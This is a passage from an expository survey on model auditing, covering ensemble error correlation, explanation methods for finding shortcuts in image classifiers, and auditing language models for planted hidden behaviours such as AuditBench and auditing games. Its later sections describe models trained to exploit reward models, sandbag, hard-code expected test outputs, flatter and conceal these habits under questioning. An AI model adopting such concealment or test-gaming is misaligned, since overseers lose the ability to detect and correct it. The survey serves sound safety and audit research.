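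They tried to predict this overlap from the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Differences in meaning between those answers did not predict it, since the corrected overlap was about 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs. A measure based on file compression did better. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the reduction in size, corrected for how often each byte occurs, measures how alike two models' writing is. The corrected overlap was 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

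How much a group gains from extra answers depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If N estimates have equally large errors and every two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied this to 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were worth even less, 1.08 to 1.31 for the median model, depending on the test. More samples barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

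Majority votes can also repeat a wrong answer that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote probably scored lower partly because it included weaker models.

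Sometimes every model in a group gets the same question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a group of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in a harder one. These rates of about 3% are far higher than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict. Some of these failures may come from errors in the answer key, but no method of choosing among the models' answers would produce one that was marked correct.

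Choosing models that differ more may help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44, so by the formula above they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was 0.07. One of each would also be equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, though the formula assumes equally large errors and the open-weight models were less accurate. On a second benchmark, the leading models lost most of their accuracy advantage, and one group of leading models shared errors about as much as the open-weight models did.

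## Using explanations to find shortcuts in image classifiers

The engineer would only think to run a stress test for the hospital tag if she already suspected that the network relied on it. If an explanation of the network's decisions showed her which parts of a radiograph led to the answer "arthritis", she might notice the tag in the corner even if she had never thought about tags.

Using explanations to find shortcuts is one form of audit, a deliberate search for what ordinary tests do not show. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, and a network can get a high score for the wrong reasons. Monitoring in use begins only after release, so if it reveals wrong diagnoses, some patients have already received them. An auditor looks for the cause before release. With black-box access, she can use only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access, which most of the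 methods below need, adds its internal activations and weights.

### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each pixel a number for its importance to one output, and the numbers together form a heatmap. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline x̄, often a black image, and gives pixel i the value

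(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels.

These methods can give different results even on a trivial network. Suppose the arthritis score is 2t + j, where t is the brightness of the tag and j measures damage to the joint. For an image with t = 1 and j = 0.5, the gradient is 2 for the tag and 1 for the joint, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2 and 0.5, which add up to the score. If the tag is absent, the gradient is still 2 for the empty corner where the tag would be, but integrated gradients gives 0. A real network may respond only when the whole tag is present, in which case the gradient in the empty corner can also be zero.

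Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a feature that the user names. The user collects images with and without the feature and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer of the network. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. Its dot product with the gradient of the class score at that layer shows whether more of the concept would raise the score. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

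The third kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image xₜ would change if a training image xᵢ counted slightly more:

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. A large negative value means the training image helped. The formula requires a lot of computation and is often inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model they had trained to imitate the network.

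### Wolves in snow and a horse's copyright tag

Much of the reputation of explanations comes from a few early successes. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which alters parts of an image and records how a classifier's output changes. They used it to show that one classifier was identifying wolves by the snow in the background.

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that seemed to recognise horses. The heatmaps highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of many horse pictures. Researchers call such cases "Clever Hans" effects, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

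The same study introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for a whole collection of images and groups similar ones, so that nobody has to inspect thousands of them one by one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates the method with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps fell into two groups, one for zeros that the network classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape.

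In both early cases, the investigators could recognise the shortcut once they saw it, because it takes no expertise to know that snow is not part of a wolf and a copyright notice is not part of a horse. The cases therefore do not show how well explanations work when the shortcut is harder to see or judge.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by adding shortcuts to the training images. Their three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and naming the breed of a dog. In each task, they added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a text tag (the letters "MGH" on the hand radiographs), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

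They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network now assigned to that class. They called this share the spurious score. For example, if adding the tag to 200 such radiographs moves 180 of them into the affected class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

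The score is a matched-pair stress test, so computing it requires knowing the signal. The thresholds also leave out networks that rely only partly on a shortcut. In the engineer's example, a network that gave equal weight to the tag and the joint would change its answer on about half the images and fit neither category.

For the attribution methods, the researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their three main measures were:

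- known signal: how closely a spurious network's heatmap for an image with the signal matches an ideal map that marks only the signal (high is good);
- unknown signal: how closely the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks match on images without the signal (high is bad, because the faulty network then looks sound);
- false alarm: how closely the two networks' heatmaps match on images with the signal (high is bad, because the sound network then looks faulty).

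The table gives the average scores for the hand radiographs.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

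All four methods marked a known tag fairly well and a known blur badly. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag but also had the highest false-alarm score. Normal networks did not rely on the tag, yet their heatmaps still resembled the ideal map of it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. The blur results are less certain, because an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same known-signal comparison.

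Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. The scores for guided backpropagation support this. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' rule, so their maps did differ between faulty and sound networks. But maps from two sound networks trained with different seeds might differ as much, and a difference is useful only if it leads the user to the tag.

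Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. ACE, a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

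When a test image contained the signal, influence ranking returned more training images with the signal for the faulty network than for the normal one. It also returned more images from the test image's own class, which is a common sign of a good explanation. An engineer who didn't know about the signal could therefore mistake the faulty network for the better one.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge networks that classified dog breeds. Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals, while the others were "blinded", meaning they received no warning. All participants saw a network's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the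 median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, blinded | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, blinded | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No blinded group clearly rejected the spurious network. Among those who had received a warning, only the group with TCAV did.

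The explanations still had some effect. Blinded participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. Influence ranking lowered both ratings to 3, so it made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. A rating of 3 may lead a careful hospital to investigate, but it would not stop the network's release by itself.

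### Three conditions for exposing a shortcut

These results fit an argument about when an explanation exposes a false assumption to its reader. Three things have to be true:

1. The image she inspects contains the signal.
2. The method marks the signal.
3. She recognises what it marks as something the network should not use.

The engineer's tag meets the first condition at the hospital, where half the radiographs carry one. If tags were rare, a small sample might contain none, and the clinic's radiographs have no tags at all. She must also ask for an explanation of the output "arthritis", since that is the answer the tag supports. The planted blur also meets the first condition, because it covered the background of the images in the affected class.

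The first condition has an exception when a method also examines the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to separate sheep from cows in photographs with a planted red patch. The network misclassified a sheep as a cow in a photograph without the patch, so an ordinary heatmap of that photograph could not reveal the cause. The researchers found the training image that had most influenced the answer, then computed which of its pixels were responsible, and the patch stood out.

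The tag and the blur differ on the second condition, because the heatmaps marked the tag but mostly failed to mark the blur. Even a heatmap that covered the whole background would show only which area the network used, not whether the blur, the brightness or something else in that area mattered. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives sensitivity to geometric transformations as another dependence that attribution can miss.

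The tag's success on this condition may also mean less than it seems to. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the watermark on half of each, and no watermark. The first group of networks relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 when it was still more common on dogs, but 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals.

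Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to compare heatmaps of the same test images with and without the watermark. Whether an image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been linked to dogs in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. The researchers conclude that attribution mostly follows features that stand out in the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

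Watermarks did, however, affect the networks that had never seen one. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so some of the highlighting may reflect a real effect on the output. But a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. This applies to the horse classifier too, because Clark and colleagues included LRP with the settings from the 2019 study. An auditor still needs a matched-pair test to confirm the reliance.

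For the third condition, the engineer can read a hospital's name and knows it is not a sign of arthritis. A slightly soft background is harder to notice and could pass for an ordinary difference between X-ray machines. A patient's sex is harder still, because networks can predict it from chest radiographs and brain scans, but people generally can't identify the features the networks use.

### Information that readers cannot see

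The third condition assumes a human reader. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, replaces that reader with a trained classifier. If the classifier can distinguish a spurious network's explanations from a normal network's, the explanations must contain some information about the difference. In theory, the classifier's lowest possible loss is 1 bit minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets of explanations differ. This loss was hard to estimate in practice, so the explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks that were not used to train it, with 0.5 being chance.

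Cardozo and colleagues also constructed ideal heatmaps that marked a planted stripe perfectly and others that were pure noise. They wanted a new measure because the unknown-signal measure of Adebayo and colleagues gave both kinds nearly the same score, 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. The divergence scores were 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image) to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each type and tested it on the other 30. On flat shapes, heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influence ranking 0.80 to 0.89. On three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored 0.99 or more, while influence ranking scored 0.68 to 0.87.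 Concept extraction, which estimates the concepts a network has encoded, did worse in most comparisons.

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the heatmaps came from images that had no planted signal and belonged to unaffected classes. People could see nothing obviously wrong in these heatmaps. The first condition therefore does not hold for every possible reader, since a trained classifier can detect a spurious network from them.

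This doesn't give the engineer a usable test, though. The classifier was trained on networks with the same planted signal it later had to detect, so she would need dozens of networks she already knew relied on hospital tags. The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the signal. And its output is only yes or no, so she would still have to find the tag.

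### Searching without a named suspect

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce the role of the human reader. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts linked to attributes that people can't see in an image, such as sex. They compare the audited network with one trained on balanced data and another trained to predict the attribute. For each network, they divide the heatmaps into regions and rank the regions by importance over the whole test set. If the audited network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than it should, the network may be using the attribute. All three networks receive the same images, which should cancel some of the effect of conspicuous edges. But the auditor must choose the attribute in advance and have it labelled.

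Pooling heatmaps requires less prior knowledge. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that summarizing heatmaps over a dataset revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. But when Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label which images contained a shortcut, it performed poorly on complex features and on data in which very few images broke the link between shortcut and class. Auditors most need help with such data, because held-out accuracy is least informative there.

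*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to find spurious correlations without human annotation. Its method maps the relations between concepts inside a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and looks for concepts that the network relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased environment. Someone still has to decide which environment counts as unbiased. If the engineer used the hospital's own radiographs as the reference, the tag would seem to belong with arthritis.

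Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model to automate the search for stress tests. The model proposes a feature that an image network might rely on, then generates or edits images to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, it predicts which new images will score high and which low. If the predictions fail, it revises the conclusion and tries again, up to ten times. The method needs only the network's scores, and because the model makes its own images, it doesn't depend on finding an existing image that contains the signal.

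The researchers tested the agent on 130 object recognisers with 18 types of planted dependence, such as a bird detector that responded fully only to birds on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the recognisers' behaviour better than those of earlier methods, including an agent that did not check its conclusions. In ten further models with two dependences each, it found both in four of the five that required both features, but in only one of the five that responded to either feature, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent without self-checking never found both.

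It also examined two widely used networks without altering them. It reported that CLIP, which matches images with text, relied on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The planted dependences were easier to find than most learned shortcuts. Li and colleagues built each one by combining an object detector with a detector for a feature they had described in words, so every fault had a short description. The agent did less well when the dependence contradicted common associations, perhaps because its language model had learned the same associations. The agent also relies on realistic generated images, which may be hard to produce for radiographs.

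*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a method on shortcuts that networks learned in training, though the networks classified sound recordings rather than images. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Given no information about the shortcuts, the method clearly described three of the four. It described the fourth, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in classifiers that had not learned one.

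## Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

In image classifiers, auditors mostly look for shortcuts that are features of the input, such as a tag, which a matched-pair test can check. With a language model, there may be no single feature to test. The model may have a conditional behaviour, such as praising all work by people from a certain company while judging everyone else's normally. Matched pairs would expose this behaviour if the auditor thought of changing the author's employer, but she could change thousands of other details in a conversation instead.

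A hidden objective is harder still to identify, because it can produce many different habits. Suppose a model puts chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong. Its training data may have contained too many such recipes, or training may have taught it to produce whatever earns a high score, and chocolate recipes happen to score well. Both explanations fit the recipes, but under the second the model would also behave oddly in poems or computer code, wherever the scoring has flaws. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can be asked about its own behaviour, but its answer may be false.

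### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have some knowledge or behaviour that it does not reveal under ordinary questioning, and auditors who don't know the secret try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced these games in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are networks that predict how highly people would rate a response, and developers use them to train language models.

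Other researchers later built an open copy of this model from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, report that its training combined synthetic documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and learning from pairs of better and worse responses to suppress disclosure. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give an example of the story behind such documents, in which a fictional study from December 2024 finds that reward models favour things users dislike, fictional follow-up studies confirm the finding, and people share examples of recipes with misplaced chocolate. Before it sees any demonstration, a model can learn from such documents which errors it could exploit.

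Three of the four teams in the 2025 game detected the objective. Two of the study's techniques avoid having the model answer as the assistant, the role in which it has learned to withhold the secret information. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text.

Three successes in four attempts are weak evidence of how well auditing works in general. Even if the teams had been alike, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. In a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team tried to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and could not identify them with black-box access alone. The game involved only ten models and could not be repeated, because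 auditors who have learned the answer are no longer blind, so Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a detection rate. They also warn that methods that succeed once the auditor knows which models are sandbagging might still have failed in the game.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with a language model, which can start over any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests, but only in discussions of policy. Another writes code that just returns the results the tests expect when it is given a programming problem with no solution.

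The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the search too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They used an automated attacker to extract confessions and a language model to rewrite the responses without the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning used only the rewritten responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced the models that confessed least. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and these two training methods gave 56 models.

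The investigator was an agent (a language model that chooses its own actions) built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could send messages to the model under audit, hold long conversations with it and set the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

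Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses. The scores therefore measure how often the agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

### The tools

Most of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. User sampling and text completion are the two techniques from the 2025 game. Another tool, the separate auditing program Petri, turns short instructions into long test conversations. The agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri's judge had scored as most worrying or bizarre.

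Sheshadri and colleagues also built "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, an auxiliary language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results, so the agent does not have to write good inputs itself.

The white-box tools read or change the model's activations. A steering vector is the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer. Adding this vector to the activations pushes the model's output towards one of the two texts. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would predict from that layer.

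A sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into parts that people can label. In the standard version, it turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then reconstructs the activation as ĥ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The penalty λ pushes most of the numbers to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few active features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In AuditBench, the tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts, took the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

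An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, they replace the oracle's own activation h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under audit. The scaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about system prompts, classifies texts and predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

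One of their tests used models that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The word's absence from the text matters because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can seem to read a model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and answered from that.

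### Success rates

The table shows how often the agent found the planted behaviour, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

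The best tools were all black-box. Chat alone did reasonably well because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies even when questioning the model never produces an admission.

Results depended heavily on the model's training. Averaged over tools, success was 51.3% on models that learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, but only 22.2% on models that learned from transcripts and had KTO. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on transcript-trained ones. Its lead in the table therefore comes mostly from the document-trained models, which learned from raw text, the same format that the tool produces.

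The five white-box tools followed the same pattern. They averaged 46.9% on the easiest class of models, against 40.2% for chat alone, but on the KTO models they averaged three to four points less than chat.

### Two cases in which a tool helped

One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using sparse autoencoders. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy until a selective bias appeared. The agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

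Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both versions had supervised training against confession. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the detail it needed for a matched-pair test. It then tried users from several AI companies and saw that the model treated those from Anthropic differently.

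### Why evidence does not always lead to identification

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglect good tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed the behaviours of some document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those models in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often wasted it by supplying words that the model would probably have written anyway.

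A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a search that would have succeeded. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified withholding information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering hurt the agents' results more, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

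Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. For the model that returned the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the behaviour would see the connection at once, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Agents also misread black-box evidence. For example, when Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, agents took this for flattery.

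Some of this gap may close as agents improve, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. Better agents would probably call useful tools more often and spend less time on false leads, but they would still have to choose among a very large number of hypotheses.

### From planted to accidental behaviours

Developers want to find behaviours that training produced by accident. Applying AuditBench's results to such behaviours assumes that the planted behaviours are really present, that the tools detect them rather than traces of the planting, and that accidental behaviours are no harder to find.

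The behaviours do seem to be present in the Llama models, which all showed them more strongly than Llama without the added training. The evidence is weaker for a second set of models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these with criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing may be right if the model hardly shows its behaviour.

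The assumption about traces is more doubtful. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. The differences for a model trained on false facts about baking pointed to words such as "culinary".

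An agent that received this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. Using the differences alone, without asking any questions, it identified the subject for 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations did so for 39%. The agent that received the differences was less good at identifying details, and reached a high grade on only 30% of the models.

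Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Their tests support this explanation. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces so much that the agents generally failed to identify the subject. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well.

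A tool that succeeds on such a model may have detected the subject of its training data and not the behaviour itself. This may partly explain why document-trained models were easier to audit in AuditBench, since half of the conversations in the transcript-trained models' data were ordinary. The invented Anthropic users probably also came from the training data. Auditors can use such traces, but they can't count on finding them elsewhere. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace from the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant.

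That result also makes it risky to assume that accidental behaviours are no harder to find than deliberately trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that behaviours which emerge diffusely may be harder to detect than theirs. But their models may be harder to audit than real ones in one respect, because they were explicitly trained not to confess. A model that acquires a habit by accident may describe it freely when asked, if it is able to.

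AuditBench contains one accidental behaviour, which the researchers discovered after a first round of experiments. They had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for faults they had not planted, and it found that some models kept writing after the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, although the researchers had assumed that all the examples of good responses were the assistant's own.

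They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On a test designed to provoke the fault, its rate in the worst affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. This shows that auditors can find an accidental behaviour, but this one was frequent and needed no special trigger. Such a scan would be much less likely to find a behaviour that appears only when a model talks to one company's staff.

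These doubts matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects hidden behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it detects them only 22% of the time, the probability is still about 8%. Repeating the audit with the same tool helps less than an independent audit would, because the tool tends to miss the same behaviours again.

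### Training models to report on themselves

Models can lie when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make them more honest by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges built from 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers correctly in half the exchanges and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

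The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking flights only with American Airlines although they cost far more. They instructed the model to keep this objective confidential, then asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers by F1, which combines the share of real cases it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and the original model 0. Further questions led the fine-tuned model to reveal 28% to 100% of the objectives' details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story reduced this share on only one of the four tasks. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about a hidden objective.

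The training made the model more willing to confess but no less likely to carry out the secret objective. The test is also limited as a form of auditing, because the objective was always in the system prompt, where anyone with access could have read it. A model that can repeat an instruction in its prompt may still be unable to describe a tendency it learned in training.

Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model derived from Llama 3.3 and ask the model what is unusual about its behaviour.

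An AuditBench agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. The best tool in the current edition of AuditBench scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than that comparison suggested. On the open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, including one that training had not directly instilled. The unmodified copy revealed only two. Even with the adapter, the model never stated that it was trying to please a reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer that objective from a list of habits like the misplaced chocolate.

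The adapter also did worse on behaviours already present in the model the researchers started from. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when fine-tuning had added them later, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting model already had them. Accidental behaviours in a released model are more like those already present at the start. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapter's success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and the details of the fine-tuning. The paper proposes training a separate adapter for each model on that model's fine-tuning data, which requires access to the data.

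### Audits in a developer's own reports

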